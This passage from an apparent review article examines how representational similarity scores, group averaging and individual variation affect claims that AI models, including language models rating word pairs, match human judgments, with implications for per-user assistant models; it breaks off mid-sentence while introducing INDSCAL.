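In the first set, situations that have more to do with work are also more formal. The person's dissimilarities for the six pairs are 3, 8, 10, 5, 7 and 2, and the model's are 3, 7, 8, 4, 5 and 1. Both put the pairs in the same order, so Spearman's correlation is 1. In the second set, situations that have more to do with work are not always more formal. The person thinks the board meeting is most like the pizza night, while the model puts it closest to the wedding. The squared differences in rank add up to 40, so the correlation for the same person and model is now 1 − 240/210, or −0.14.

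Dujmović and colleagues produced this effect in trained networks. They added a single pixel to each photograph in a set with ten categories, and the pixel's position indicated the category. They placed the pixels close together for categories that an ordinary network represented similarly. A network trained on these photographs relied entirely on the pixel, classifying them perfectly with it and doing little better than guessing without it. Yet on photographs with the pixel, its RSA score with the ordinary network was close to the maximum. The score was much lower when the pixel positions did not follow the ordinary network's similarities.

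Those positions were contrived, so Dujmović and colleagues ran another experiment using only the natural grouping of the categories. They put the pixels for people and animals near one another, away from those for inanimate objects, and the pixels for faces close together. The resulting network matched human brain recordings as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did. Many real features might follow the same grouping, since pictures of cats and dogs tend to be alike in shape, color and texture.

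Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't show whether such features explain the high scores in published studies. They don't reject RSA, but they object to inferring similar mechanisms from similar matrices. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), features that occur together in the test items can also inflate centered kernel alignment, another common measure of how similar two networks are.

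### Better items, less fitting and other measures

Dujmović and colleagues recommend testing models on items on which they disagree, as do Avitan and Golan. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) tested this approach in a simulation with face images. Sets of faces chosen to make the candidate models disagree identified the correct model more often than random sets did. The simulation scored models by correlating dissimilarities, so it doesn't show how much such items would help after fitting a flexible W.

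Restricting the fit can also make scores more accurate. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) describes a test with pairs of artificial embeddings whose true correlation was known. When the researchers only rotated one embedding to match the other, the estimated correlation had an average error of −0.004. A full linear fit overestimated the correlation by 0.063 on average, even on new data. For example, a true correlation of 0.5 came out as 0.496 with rotation and 0.588 with the full fit.

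Rotation can't help in the odd-one-out task, though, because it leaves every inner product unchanged, so the network would make the same choices. Researchers would have to restrict W in other ways, such as using fewer weights or forbidding negative ones.

Unsupervised alignment asks whether the similarities alone are enough to identify the objects. RSA compares a person's dog with the model's dog because the researcher has labeled both. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks*, removed the labels and had a program match the objects in one matrix to those in the other. The program looks for the matching, Γ, that makes this sum as small as possible:

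Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

D_ij is the dissimilarity between objects i and j for people, and D′_kl is the dissimilarity between objects k and l for the model. Γ_ik is large if the program matches i to k. The sum is small when objects that are far apart for people are matched to objects that are equally far apart for the model.

This distinguished between networks that had similar RSA scores. On the THINGS objects, RSA correlations were about 0.4 for networks trained with labels and for most networks trained on images alone, and about 0.5 for CLIP networks. But the program matched about 20% of the 1,854 objects correctly for the best CLIP networks and 10% for some networks trained with labels. For networks trained on images alone, it did no better than chance (about 0.05%). Some of these networks still grouped objects into broad categories much as people do, which helps explain their RSA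 scores.

The search can settle on a poor matching, and many of the CLIP and label-trained networks scored near chance unless Takahashi and colleagues selected the most accurate of 500 attempts. The method also can't distinguish between features that vary together. In the first set of situations above, of the 24 ways to match the person's four situations to the model's, the correct one gives the smallest sum, even though the person compares them by work and the model by formality.

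Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, compare two systems using only the information that matters for a particular decision. If the task is telling cats from dogs, they find the direction in each system's representation that best separates the two categories. Each picture's position along that direction measures how catlike or doglike it is to that system. They then correlate the two systems' positions separately for cats and for dogs, so that the difference between the categories doesn't raise the correlation. A high correlation for the cats means that the same cats tend to be closest to the dog side in both systems.

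In recordings from two monkeys, the correlation between the animals was about 0.57. The average correlation between the monkeys and 43 image networks was 0.29, and it was lower for networks that classified images more accurately. Qian and colleagues warn against assuming that the results apply to people. Their measure would help if a person and a model agreed mainly on things that don't affect the decision. But if two features also vary together within each category, the measure could still give a high score to a model that uses the wrong feature.

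### What a high score means for a user model

Avitan and Golan studied image networks, not models of individual users, so any conclusion about user models is an inference from their results. A high score is good evidence that a model will predict the user's judgments of items like those tested, but not that it groups things for the same reasons as the user.

Suppose the person in the example wants an assistant to hold calls during work events. An assistant that goes by formality would do well with board meetings, team lunches and picnics, so more board meetings and picnics would not reveal its mistake. But it would hold calls the person wanted to take at the colleague's wedding, and put through calls the person wanted held on pizza night.

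One well-chosen question could show whether a person groups events by work or by formality. Asked for the odd one out among the board meeting, the pizza night and the wedding, a person who goes by work would pick the wedding, and one who goes by formality would pick the pizza night. Choosing questions this way matters more for a single user than for a large experiment, because few users will answer thousands of triplets, and even with thousands the right network scored best less than 20% of the time. A user model might need fewer answers if it had fewer weights to fit or fewer competing models to rule out, but Avitan and Golan didn't test that case.

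## Language models rating 67 words: agreement with the group and with each person

The THINGS data contain too few answers from each participant to compare a model with individual people. A smaller experiment in *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Ogg, Bose and colleagues, December 2024, later revised) avoids this problem. It compared language models with eight people who had each rated all 2,211 pairs of 67 words.

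The words name people and body parts ("chef"), animals ("cow"), natural objects ("carrot") and man-made objects ("phone"). The ratings came from a brain study published in 2014, in which participants moved a slider to show how related in meaning two words were. Ogg and colleagues used the ratings of the eight participants who had finished all three sessions, each of whom had rated every pair once.

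The language models rated the same pairs from 0 to 100. To imitate a group of participants, the researchers ran each model 24 times and addressed it by a different name in each run. They made the names by combining eight surnames with Ms., Mr. and Dr., as in "Ms. Olson" and "Dr. Kim". A title and surname give a model almost no information about how someone thinks of cows or phones.

### Agreement with the group average

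Ogg and colleagues averaged the eight people's ratings into one dissimilarity matrix and each model's 24 runs into another, then calculated Spearman's correlation between the two. They also repeated the experiment without names.

| Model | Version | With simulated identities | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | June 2023 | 0.456 | 0.521 |
| GPT-4 | November 2023 | 0.696 | 0.708 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.736 | 0.746 |
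| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 0.740 | 0.758 |

All four models are more than two years old. The newer versions agreed better with the group, and all four did slightly better without the names. GloVe, an older word-embedding method like FastText, reached 0.643, well above GPT-3.5.

The models agreed more closely with people on pairs from the same category, such as a cow and a goat, than on pairs from different categories, such as a cow and a phone. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.781 for same-category pairs and 0.598 for different-category pairs. The models that agreed best with people rated most different-category pairs near zero, while people saw some of these pairs as more related than others.

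The eight people's average ratings resemble the judgments of a much larger group. For the 55 words that also appear in THINGS, the average correlated at 0.729 with similarities calculated from SPoSE, which is based on choices among photographs by thousands of other people. GPT-4o's ratings of the words correlated with the SPoSE similarities at 0.686. Its ratings of photographs correlated at 0.606, or at 0.653 when it first described each photograph in words and then rated the descriptions.

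### Agreement with individual people

The correlations between pairs of the eight people ranged from 0.363 to 0.654, with a median of 0.504. GPT-4o's correlation with the group average was higher than all of these.

Individual runs agreed less well with individual people. The best match, at 0.633, was between a run of GPT-4o-mini and the participant labeled S5. This is weak evidence that the run captured anything particular to S5. Each model had 24 runs, which makes 192 pairings with the eight people, so the highest score is probably partly due to luck. S5 may also have fairly typical views, which many runs would match well. Stronger evidence would be a run that matched S5 more closely than other runs did, and did so again on new words.

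The runs were also much more alike than the people were. Ogg and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if all raters give identical ratings. It was 0.49 for the people and between 0.58 and 0.71 for GPT-3.5, depending on the settings. GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o were even more uniform. An earlier version of the study, *Measuring Alignment between Human and Artificial Intelligence with Representational Similarity Analysis* (Ogg and Wolmetz, 2024), also found that GPT-4 agreed better with the group than GPT-3.5 did but varied less from run to run.

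A model's ratings can vary as much between runs as people's ratings vary between people, without varying in the same way. Runs of one small model, Gemma-7b, had an intraclass correlation of 0.42, so their ratings varied slightly more than the people's did. But their average correlated with the human average at only 0.502.

### Why the group score is higher

Averaging can explain why a model agrees better with the group than with any member of it. Suppose each person's ratings combine a structure that everyone shares with a remainder, which includes both person-specific structure and slips. Let ρ be the correlation between any two people and r the model's correlation with the shared structure.

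If each person's ratings have a variance of 1, the shared structure accounts for ρ of it, because it is all that two people have in common. The remainder accounts for 1 − ρ. The shared structure then correlates at √ρ with one person's ratings. A model that captures only shared structure has this expected correlation with one person:

r√ρ

Averaging n people doesn't change the shared structure, but their remainders partly cancel, which reduces the variance of the remainder to (1 − ρ)/n. The shared structure's share of the variance rises to nρ/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). This is the general form of the Spearman-Brown formula, which the first section used for two halves of a group. The model's expected correlation with the average is:

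r√[nρ/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)]

Both expressions are cases of the attenuation formula, which the psychologist Charles Spearman devised to show how unreliable measurements weaken a correlation. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the expected correlation as the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Both expressions treat the model's reliability as 1.

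For the eight people, ρ is about 0.504, which makes the square root in the second expression 0.944. GPT-4o's group score of 0.740 therefore gives r = 0.740/0.944 = 0.784. GPT-4o's expected correlation with one person is then 0.784 × √0.504, or about 0.56. Using the score without identities, 0.758, gives 0.57.

The group score also depends on how many people the researchers average. The table shows the expected scores for GPT-4o and for a model that captures the shared structure perfectly.

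| People in the average | GPT-4o (r = 0.784) | Perfect shared structure (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| 24 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

The model and its fit to each person are the same in every row. A study with 100 participants would report a higher score than one with eight, even though the model would be no more useful to any participant.

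GPT-4o's expected correlation with one person, 0.56, is higher than the typical correlation between two people, 0.504, even though the calculation assumes that the model captures no person-specific structure. This happens whenever r is greater than √ρ, which is 0.71 here. When one person's ratings are used to predict another's, the first person's quirks and mistakes lower the correlation, so a model without them has an advantage. A model can therefore predict a user's ratings better than another person would without capturing anything that distinguishes that user from other people.

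Nili and colleagues score a model by its average correlation with individual participants, which would give GPT-4o about 0.56 instead of 0.74. Under the assumptions above, the noise ceiling for the eight people would lie between 0.66 and 0.75. GPT-4o's score is below that range, so it misses some of the structure the people share as well as what is particular to each person.

### What the calculation assumes

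The formulas treat every pair of people as equally similar, but the correlations between pairs ranged from 0.363 to 0.654. GPT-4o probably correlates above 0.56 with some of the eight people and below 0.56 with others.

They also assume that the remainders are unrelated to one another. If three of the eight people rated words partly by where the objects are found, for example, averaging would not cancel that tendency as quickly. The model's errors must also be unrelated to the remainders. If they resembled S5's remainder, the model would fit S5 better than the formula predicts.

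The formulas also assume that everyone spreads their ratings equally widely, because someone who spreads them more widely has more influence on the average. They apply to ordinary correlations, whereas Ogg and colleagues correlated ranks. The 0.56 is therefore an estimate, but it is consistent with their observation that many runs of the better models matched individual people about as well as people matched one another.

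Each of the eight people rated each pair only once, so we can't tell how much of the remainder is person-specific structure and how much is slips. If it were all slips, no model could be expected to correlate above 0.71 with one person's ratings, but if it were all person-specific structure, a model fitted to that person, perhaps by giving them their own weights, could in principle come close to 1.

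A model can match a group's average perfectly and still get an individual's judgment wrong. In the four-situation example, a model equal to the two people's average correlates at 1.0 with that average and at 0.71 with each person, but it gets person 1's odd one out wrong. An assistant using this model would treat the dinner as a guide to the meeting, when for person 1 it is a guide to the drinks.

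Even the 0.71 overstates the fit to each person, because the average includes that person's own ratings. A third person whose ratings correlated at 0.14 with each of the other two people's would correlate at only about 0.2 with the average of those two. A fair test of individual fit therefore needs people, or at least judgments, that the researchers did not use to build the model.

### Matching ratings without matching similarities

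Group scores also depend on whether researchers compare the ratings themselves or the similarities calculated from them. Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues made both comparisons in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (January 2026, revised October).

The researchers wrote or collected 240 sentences of six kinds: conventional, idiomatic, emotional, funny, sarcastic and Gen Z slang. Half were altered versions that lacked the relevant feature, such as "eat the bullet" in place of "bite the bullet". Several language models answered 40 questions about every sentence, such as whether it was sarcastic or concerning, on a scale from 1 to 10. Each of 211 students answered the same questions about roughly 32 of the sentences.

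Bollepally and colleagues calculated one score by correlating the models' ratings with the students'. For the other, they treated the 40 ratings of each sentence as a list of numbers, calculated the distance between each pair of lists, and used RSA to compare the models' distances with the students'.

A small invented example shows how the two scores can differ. Suppose people and a model rate three sentences on two questions.

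| Sentence | Sarcastic? (people) | Sarcastic? (model) | Sad? (people) | Sad? (model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 9 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 2 | 2 |

People's six ratings correlate with the model's at 0.87, mainly because both rate all the sentences as sarcastic and none as sad. But sentence A is closest to B in people's ratings and to C in the model's. The distances for the three pairs are 1, 2 and 3 for people and 3, 1 and 2 for the model, which gives a rank correlation of −0.5.

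The real differences were smaller. The researchers tried two prompts. The second asked for a one-sentence justification and required a number from 1 to 10.

| Model | Ratings, first prompt | Similarities, first prompt | Ratings, second prompt | Similarities, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
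| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

The models matched people's ratings better than their similarities in seven of the eight comparisons, all except Llama with the first prompt. Agreement on similarities was generally better for conventional and emotional sentences than for idioms and slang.

Bollepally and colleagues conclude that similar answers can come from different underlying representations. That may be right, but averaging could explain part of the gap. They averaged the ratings over all the sentences of a kind before correlating them, which cancels some noise, while the distances involve individual sentences. It is also hard to judge how far the models fall short of human agreement, because the paper gives two different ranges for it. When the researchers split the students into two groups and compared their similarities, the correlations were between 0.95 and 1.00 in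 one passage and between 0.75 and 0.85 in another.

Performance did not improve consistently with size across three Gemma models, with 9, 27 and 31 billion parameters. The largest, Gemma 4, did well on sarcasm and slang, but agreement on the similarities of emotional sentences fell from 0.70 to 0.31 across the three models. The models belong to different generations, so they differed in more than size.

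All these scores are for the group. A student who rated 32 sentences provided distances for only 496 of the 28,680 possible pairs, so the study can't show how well a model fits any one student's similarities across the whole set.

### Newer tests of individual variation

The review *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) describes research on whether models capture differences between people as at an early stage, with conflicting findings. But several studies since the one by Ogg and colleagues have found that models vary too little. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025), a follow-up by Ogg's group, GPT-4o's average ratings of emotional words and pictures often correlated with people's at about 0.9, but the ratings from its 20 runs differed less from each other than people's ratings did.

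Raising the temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, does not always make its ratings vary much. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, asked 108 people and Llama 3.3 70B to rate someone's ability from sentences containing "even" or "only". For the sentences with "only", people's ratings averaged 4.31 out of 5, while the model answered 5 every time. The model's answers to a subset of the sentences hardly changed at temperatures from 0 to 2. When a model gives almost all the probability to one answer, repeated sampling nearly always returns that answer, and any variation is noise around a single judgment rather than a range of views.

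Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, gave small open models more detailed personas that specified race, gender, hometown, age and occupation. In one task, people had twice picked the color they associated with each of 199 words. A person's two choices were usually closer together than the choices of two different people, which suggests that people had their own associations. No model's simulated population showed this pattern as strongly as people did. Across the study's tasks, putting unrelated or scrambled Wikipedia sentences in the prompt increased variation more than the personas did. The models had only 7 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to current ones.

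Models differ from one another in lasting ways. In *Machine individuality* (2026), ten models rated words on 14 scales, and the best predictor of each model's departures from the consensus on one scale was its own departures on the others. But a model's consistent pattern of ratings won't necessarily match a particular user's. The models' ratings correlated only moderately with people's, at 0.48 to 0.67 on average.

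The most recent evidence comes from judgments about ownership. In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 42 disputes to 108 people in China and to 24 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. In one dispute, someone weaves a rabbit out of another person's grass. Participants divided 100 points among the possible owners. The researchers measured the similarity of two answers as the share of points that both gave to the same owners, so answers of 70–30 and 50–50 have a similarity of 0.8.

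The average similarity was 0.700 between two people, 0.698 between a person and a model, and 0.829 between two models. By this measure, a model matches a person about as well as another person does. But the models' answers had only about a third as much variance as people's along the main dimensions on which people differed. The models also tended to split the points more evenly than people did.

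One dispute, about a tent that a couple had shared, shows how a compromise can score well. People's answers fell into two groups, which typically gave 51 and 100 points to the partner who had bought the tent. The models' typical answer of 70 represents neither view, but its similarity is 0.81 to the first group's answer and 0.70 to the second's, compared with only 0.51 between the two groups' answers.

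In a dispute over an iron sword, the models' answers instead matched those of the larger of two groups. People formed distinct groups in 14 of the 42 disputes, but the models did so in only five. Xiao and colleagues tested the models' default answers, so a model might still reproduce a minority view if given information about the person who holds it.

Each person judged each dispute once, so the study can't show whether someone who gave the buyer all 100 points would do so again. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), differences in how people interpreted emotional scenarios correlated at 0.66 between two halves of the scenarios, which suggests that differences between people's judgments can be consistent, at least within a session.

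## Different people's concepts of penguins and politicians

If two people disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale, they may have different ideas of penguins, or one of them may have clicked the wrong button. Asking each person the same question twice helps distinguish the two cases. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues did this with 1,799 people in the United States.

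Half of the participants judged ten animals, including the finch, penguin, seal and whale. The other half judged ten American politicians, including Abraham Lincoln, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Each participant had one target, such as the penguin, and saw all 36 pairs of the other nine animals or politicians twice. For each pair, they picked the one more like the target and guessed how many people out of 100 would agree.

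People repeated their own answer 88% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If everyone had a usual answer to each question and departed from it equally often, they would have given that answer about 94% of the time.

Marti and colleagues put average agreement between people at 50%, with a range from 33% to 62%. They take this to mean that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree, but the figure can't be the share of matching answers. If a share p of people choose one of two options, two people picked at random match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 50%. The study also found questions on which nearly everyone agreed, so the average share of matching answers must be higher than 50%. The gap between self-agreement and agreement with others is therefore probably smaller than it looks.

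Even so, any gap would suggest that people's usual answers differ. Marti and colleagues sorted the participants into clusters to find out how many different sets of usual answers there were.

### Counting variants of a concept

The researchers grouped participants who gave similar sets of 36 answers and counted each group as one variant of the concept. To avoid fixing the number of groups in advance, they used a statistical model called a Chinese restaurant process, named after an imaginary restaurant with unlimited tables.

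Customers arrive one at a time. Each is more likely to join a table with more people, but may also start a new one. Suppose five people are at one table and four at another. With the setting Marti and colleagues used, the tenth customer joins the first table with probability 5/10, joins the second with probability 4/10 and starts a new one with probability 1/10. The tables are the clusters, and these rules give every possible seating plan a starting probability, or prior.

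The program starts with everyone at one table and reseats each person in turn, favoring large tables whose members gave similar answers. After many rounds, the most common seating plans show how many clusters fit the data.

With about 90 people per target, the program found 5 to 13 clusters for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two randomly chosen people were in the same cluster ranged from 14% to 70% for the animals and from 13% to 33% for the politicians.

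A sample of 90 people will miss rare variants, so Marti and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area, including those nobody has seen. Its basic form is:

estimated total = S + [(n − 1)/n] × f₁²/(2f₂)

S is the number of clusters found, n the number of people, f₁ the number of clusters with one member and f₂ the number with two. Marti and colleagues used a refined version that also uses the numbers of clusters with three and four members. Their highest estimates were about 50 clusters, and they conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning.

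### What the count depends on

Marti and colleagues set the model's noise level from the 88% self-agreement. But people gave both answers in the same session, so memory may have raised this figure, as in the repeated THINGS trials. If so, the model underestimates how much people's answers vary, and some of the concept variants it finds might not appear if the same people were tested again a week later.

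The prior matters too. Before any answers come in, the expected number of tables for 90 people in this restaurant is about five, and the chance that they all share one is only 1 in 90. Marti and colleagues got similar results with a prior that makes every seating plan equally likely. However, that prior also favors many tables, because there are far more ways to divide 90 people into many groups than into two or three. Clear enough data would outweigh either prior, but neither is built on the assumption that people share a concept.

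Clustering also relies on the assumption that people come in distinct types. If people differed by degree in how much weight they give an animal's habitat relative to its ancestry, the model could still divide them into groups, even though there would be no natural boundaries between them.

The species formula is sensitive to people who resemble nobody else. If the program finds ten clusters, four with one member and two with two, the basic formula gives an estimate of 14. Two careless participants who each form their own cluster would raise this to 21, and Marti and colleagues did not exclude any participants.

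They argue that their count is more likely to be too low, since 36 questions about nine other animals can't reveal every difference. That could also be true. The data are much better evidence that people's concepts differ than of how many variants exist.

In a second experiment, on features, 16 people listed adjectives for the animals or politicians, and 1,000 others answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?" Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Respondents agreed with their own answers 86% of the time. The model found 6 to 11 clusters for each animal and 6 to 16 for each politician.

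Marti and colleagues consider this a replication, partly because the numbers of clusters for each word in the two experiments had a cosine similarity of 0.92. But cosine similarity is high for most pairs of lists of positive numbers of similar size. For example, it is 0.81 for the lists 6, 10, 14 and 14, 10, 6, even though their orders are opposite. The two experiments also had different participants, so we can't tell from them whether someone with an unusual view of penguins in one task would have it in the other. Marti and colleagues also note that people who disagree about whether Trump is interesting may mean different things by "interesting".

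### How many others people expected to agree

Participants were poor at guessing how many others shared their view. They typically guessed about two-thirds, whether almost nobody agreed with them or as many as 80% did. Their guesses rose only for questions with the highest agreement.

People expected a majority to agree with them even when only a third of participants did, and a misclick rate of around 6% can't explain that. A few of the people whose answer almost nobody shared may have misclicked, then estimated agreement with the answer they meant to give.

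This is a problem for anyone designing assistants, because users who believe that most people group things as they do may not realize that they need to explain their grouping to the assistant.

### Do people's judgments last?

In *Characterizing the semantic and form-based similarity spaces of the mental lexicon* (Ansteeg, Leoné and Dijkstra, 2022), 55 Dutch speakers each spent 50 minutes arranging 70 nouns by meaning. Two people's matrices correlated at 0.235 on average, but the average matrices of two halves of the group correlated at 0.898. The second figure is about what the averaging formula in the previous section predicts.

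Nobody arranged the same set of words twice, so Ansteeg and colleagues predicted each of a person's arrangements from that person's others. The predictions correlated with the actual arrangements at 0.530, which suggests that people agreed with themselves more than with others. But this comparison used 15 to 25 words at a time instead of all 70, and part of the 0.530 comes from structure that everyone shares.

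The average of everyone else's matrices correlated with a person's own matrix at 0.471, not far below 0.530. So after 50 minutes of work, a person's own arrangements may have been only a slightly better guide to their judgments than the group average. Ansteeg and colleagues suggest combining the two. They also looked for groups of people who arranged the words alike but, unlike Marti and colleagues, found none.

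The best evidence of lasting differences between people comes from a retest after a week. Ferko, Blumenthal and colleagues (2022), in *Activity in perirhinal and entorhinal cortex predicts perceived visual similarities*, studied how people see small differences between objects of the same kind. Participants arranged four photographs of apples by how similar they looked, then four of staplers, and so on for ten kinds of object. In a reply to reviewers posted on Sciety, a site that collects reviews of research papers, the researchers report that 30 people did this twice, about seven days apart. They conclude that the differences between people were stable.

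Another 23 people arranged the photographs and then did a different task in a brain scanner. They watched a series of pictures and pressed one button if a picture was identical to the one before, or another if it showed a different object of the same kind. People were more likely to mistake two apples for the same apple if they had placed them close together earlier. Their errors and response times followed their own arrangements more closely than other people's. Carelessness or a habit of placing things in a certain way would not easily explain this, because the second task involved no arranging. However, the task tested fine visual differences, and people's views of social situations may be more stable or less stable than their judgments of those differences.

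### High reliability and low agreement in newer data

In *Food, mammals, & countries*, Izydorczyk and Bröder (2026) collected similarity ratings for 80 foods, 80 countries and 80 mammals. Each participant rated 158 of the 3,160 pairs in one domain, and the final samples had between 520 and 671 people.

| | Food | Countries | Mammals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the average | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
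| One person's correlation with the average of the others | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Share of variance due to the pair | 35% | 22% | 49% |
| Share due to the person's general level of ratings | 20% | 19% | 16% |
| Remaining share | 45% | 59% | 35% |
| People dropped for low agreement with the average | 35 | 98 | 7 |

The averages are reliable in all three domains, but individuals' ratings match them much less closely for countries than for mammals. The variance due to the pair reflects views people share, such as that Canada and the United States are alike. The variance due to the person comes from some people giving higher ratings to every pair, which doesn't change which countries they consider most alike.

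The remaining share in the table, calculated by subtraction, includes both personal views of particular pairs and rating mistakes. Nobody rated a pair twice, so the data can't show how much comes from each.

People may differ more than these figures suggest, because Izydorczyk and Bröder dropped anyone whose ratings correlated with the average at less than 0.25 before the analysis. For countries, this removed about one in six of the people who had passed the other checks. Some of them probably knew little geography, as the researchers suggest, but the rule would also remove someone who consistently held an unusual view.

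### Different readings of the task

A lasting difference in answers can also come from how people understand the question. In *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013) gave 16 people 96 color photographs of faces, bodies, animals, fruits, tools and other things, and told them, "Please arrange these objects according to their similarity." The researchers didn't specify the kind of similarity because they wanted to see which properties people would use on their own.

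Fifteen of the 16 participants reported arranging the photographs mainly by the kind of thing each one showed, while the other, S11, used shape. S11's dissimilarity matrix resembled those of simple computer models of image features more than those of the other participants.

S11 presumably knew that a carrot is food and a stop sign isn't, but may have taken "similarity" to mean similarity of shape. There was only one session, so we don't know whether S11 would have used shape again. Even a retest might not reveal the reason, since a person can misread an instruction the same way twice. It would be more useful to ask S11 to arrange the photographs by kind and the others to arrange them by shape. If the differences then disappeared, they came from how people interpreted the task.

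Instructions can greatly change how people arrange the same words. The Dutch participants also arranged the 70 nouns by sound and by spelling, and the group averages for those tasks correlated with the average for meaning at only about 0.12. Ansteeg and colleagues excluded ten other people who misunderstood the instructions or sorted by the wrong property in at least one session.

In an experiment in *Individualizing Representational Similarity Analysis* (2021), four groups arranged the same images by background, color, function or shape, and a fifth group arranged them freely. The average free arrangement resembled the average arrangement by function. Most people may therefore interpret similarity in much the same way when given no criterion, but an average can't show how many individuals interpreted it differently.

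Some of the variants that Marti and colleagues counted could also be different readings of the question. A person who says a penguin is more like a whale than a chicken may be thinking of where the animals live, while someone who chooses the chicken may be thinking of how they are related. Both may know the same facts about penguins. Each participant judged only one target, so we can't tell whether those who went by habitat for the penguin would have done the same for the seal.

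An assistant could make the same mistake with a user. Someone who arranges their events by time of day may still decide whether to take calls based on how much each event has to do with work.

### Structure that only the average has

Averaging reduces noise, but the resulting "average person" may not resemble any actual participant. Marti and colleagues credit the psychologists Ledyard Tucker and Samuel Messick with observing this in 1963.

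Suppose three people rate how different three situations are, from 1 to 9.

| Pair | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner with the boss and drinks with friends | 1 | 1 | 9 | 3.7 |
| Drinks with friends and a call to a parent | 1 | 9 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Dinner with the boss and a call to a parent | 9 | 1 | 1 | 3.7 |

Ana's ratings can't be shown as distances on a map. If the dinner is 1 from the drinks and the drinks are 1 from the call, the dinner and the call can be at most 2 apart, but she rated them 9. Ben's and Chloe's ratings have the same problem. The average of all three people's ratings, however, fits exactly on a map, as a triangle with three equal sides. A researcher who saw only the average might conclude that people represent these situations as points in a space, which isn't true of Ana, Ben or Chloe.

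Ashby, Maddox and Lee (1994) warn in *On the Dangers of Averaging Across Subjects When Using Multidimensional Scaling* that a standard multidimensional scaling model will probably fit averaged judgments well, whatever structure the individual judgments have. It may do so even if it fits none of the individuals, so a good fit to the average is not evidence that the model describes the people.

Averaging can also hide how people combine differences across dimensions when they judge similarity. One rule for distance adds up the differences on each dimension, and another takes the straight-line distance. In *Avoiding the dangers of averaging across subjects when using multidimensional scaling*, Lee and Pope (2003) describe a simulation in which Ashby and colleagues generated noisy data with one rule and found that a different rule could fit the average better. Lee and Pope argue for choosing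 between models with a Bayesian measure that accounts for the number of dimensions as well as the fit. This may prevent some wrong conclusions, but even the best model of an average might not describe any individual.

The warning probably applies to the THINGS dimensions too. They predict the pooled choices well, but that doesn't show that any one participant uses all 66.

### Linking a person's judgments to their own brain responses

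If unusual judgments were only noise, they should have no particular connection to the brain of the person who made them. Charest, Kievit and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Unique semantic space in the brain of each beholder predicts perceived similarity* by comparing people's similarity judgments with their brain scans. The study had 20 participants, according to a form Ferko and colleagues completed for the journal eLife.

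The researchers build two dissimilarity matrices for each person, one from their judgments of the objects and one from their brain responses to them. They correlate the person's brain matrix with that person's own judgments, then with each other person's, and subtract the average of the other people's correlations from the person's own. For example, if the correlation is 0.15 with the person's own judgments and averages 0.10 with other people's, the difference is 0.05. Structure that everyone shares raises both correlations, so a reliably positive difference points to something specific to the person.

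Charest and colleagues found such a link in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects. According to Ferko and colleagues, the link held for pictures of things with personal meaning, such as the participant's own car or bicycle, but not for unfamiliar objects.

Ferko and colleagues used the same measure with their photographs of apples, staplers and other objects, which were not personal. They found a link in two regions further along the visual pathway, the perirhinal and anterolateral entorhinal cortex. Patterns in the earlier regions matched the group's average judgments instead. Personal meaning is therefore not always necessary for the link, although the two studies differed in their tasks and the regions they examined.

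A link to the brain is evidence that the differences are more than mistakes with the mouse. But it doesn't rule out a different interpretation of the task. S11's brain might also respond strongly to shape, or S11 might have been paying attention to shape in the scanner.

The result for personal objects may matter most for user models. The photographs in THINGS show objects with no special meaning for the participants, but an assistant deals with a user's own colleagues, family and routines. If people differ more about things they know well, tests with generic photographs will underestimate how much a model needs to learn about each user.

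## Fitting an image-similarity model to each of eight people

A model can use the same dimensions for everyone and learn only how much weight each person gives them. Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for eight people, using a neural network, in *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*. The idea is much older than neural networks that recognize photographs.

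### Shared dimensions with personal weights

Until the 1960s, researchers usually averaged similarity judgments over people before looking for dimensions, and treated the differences between people as random. Heiser (2016) describes one exception, in which Tucker and Messick sorted people into "points of view" and made a separate map of the items for each. In *Analysis of individual differences in multidimensional scaling*, Carroll and Chang (1970) objected that this was hardly better than making a separate map for every person. They thought it would be very surprising if those maps had nothing in common.

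In their method, INDSCAL, everyone shares one map but each person stretches or shrinks its axes. The distance between items j and k for a particular person is:

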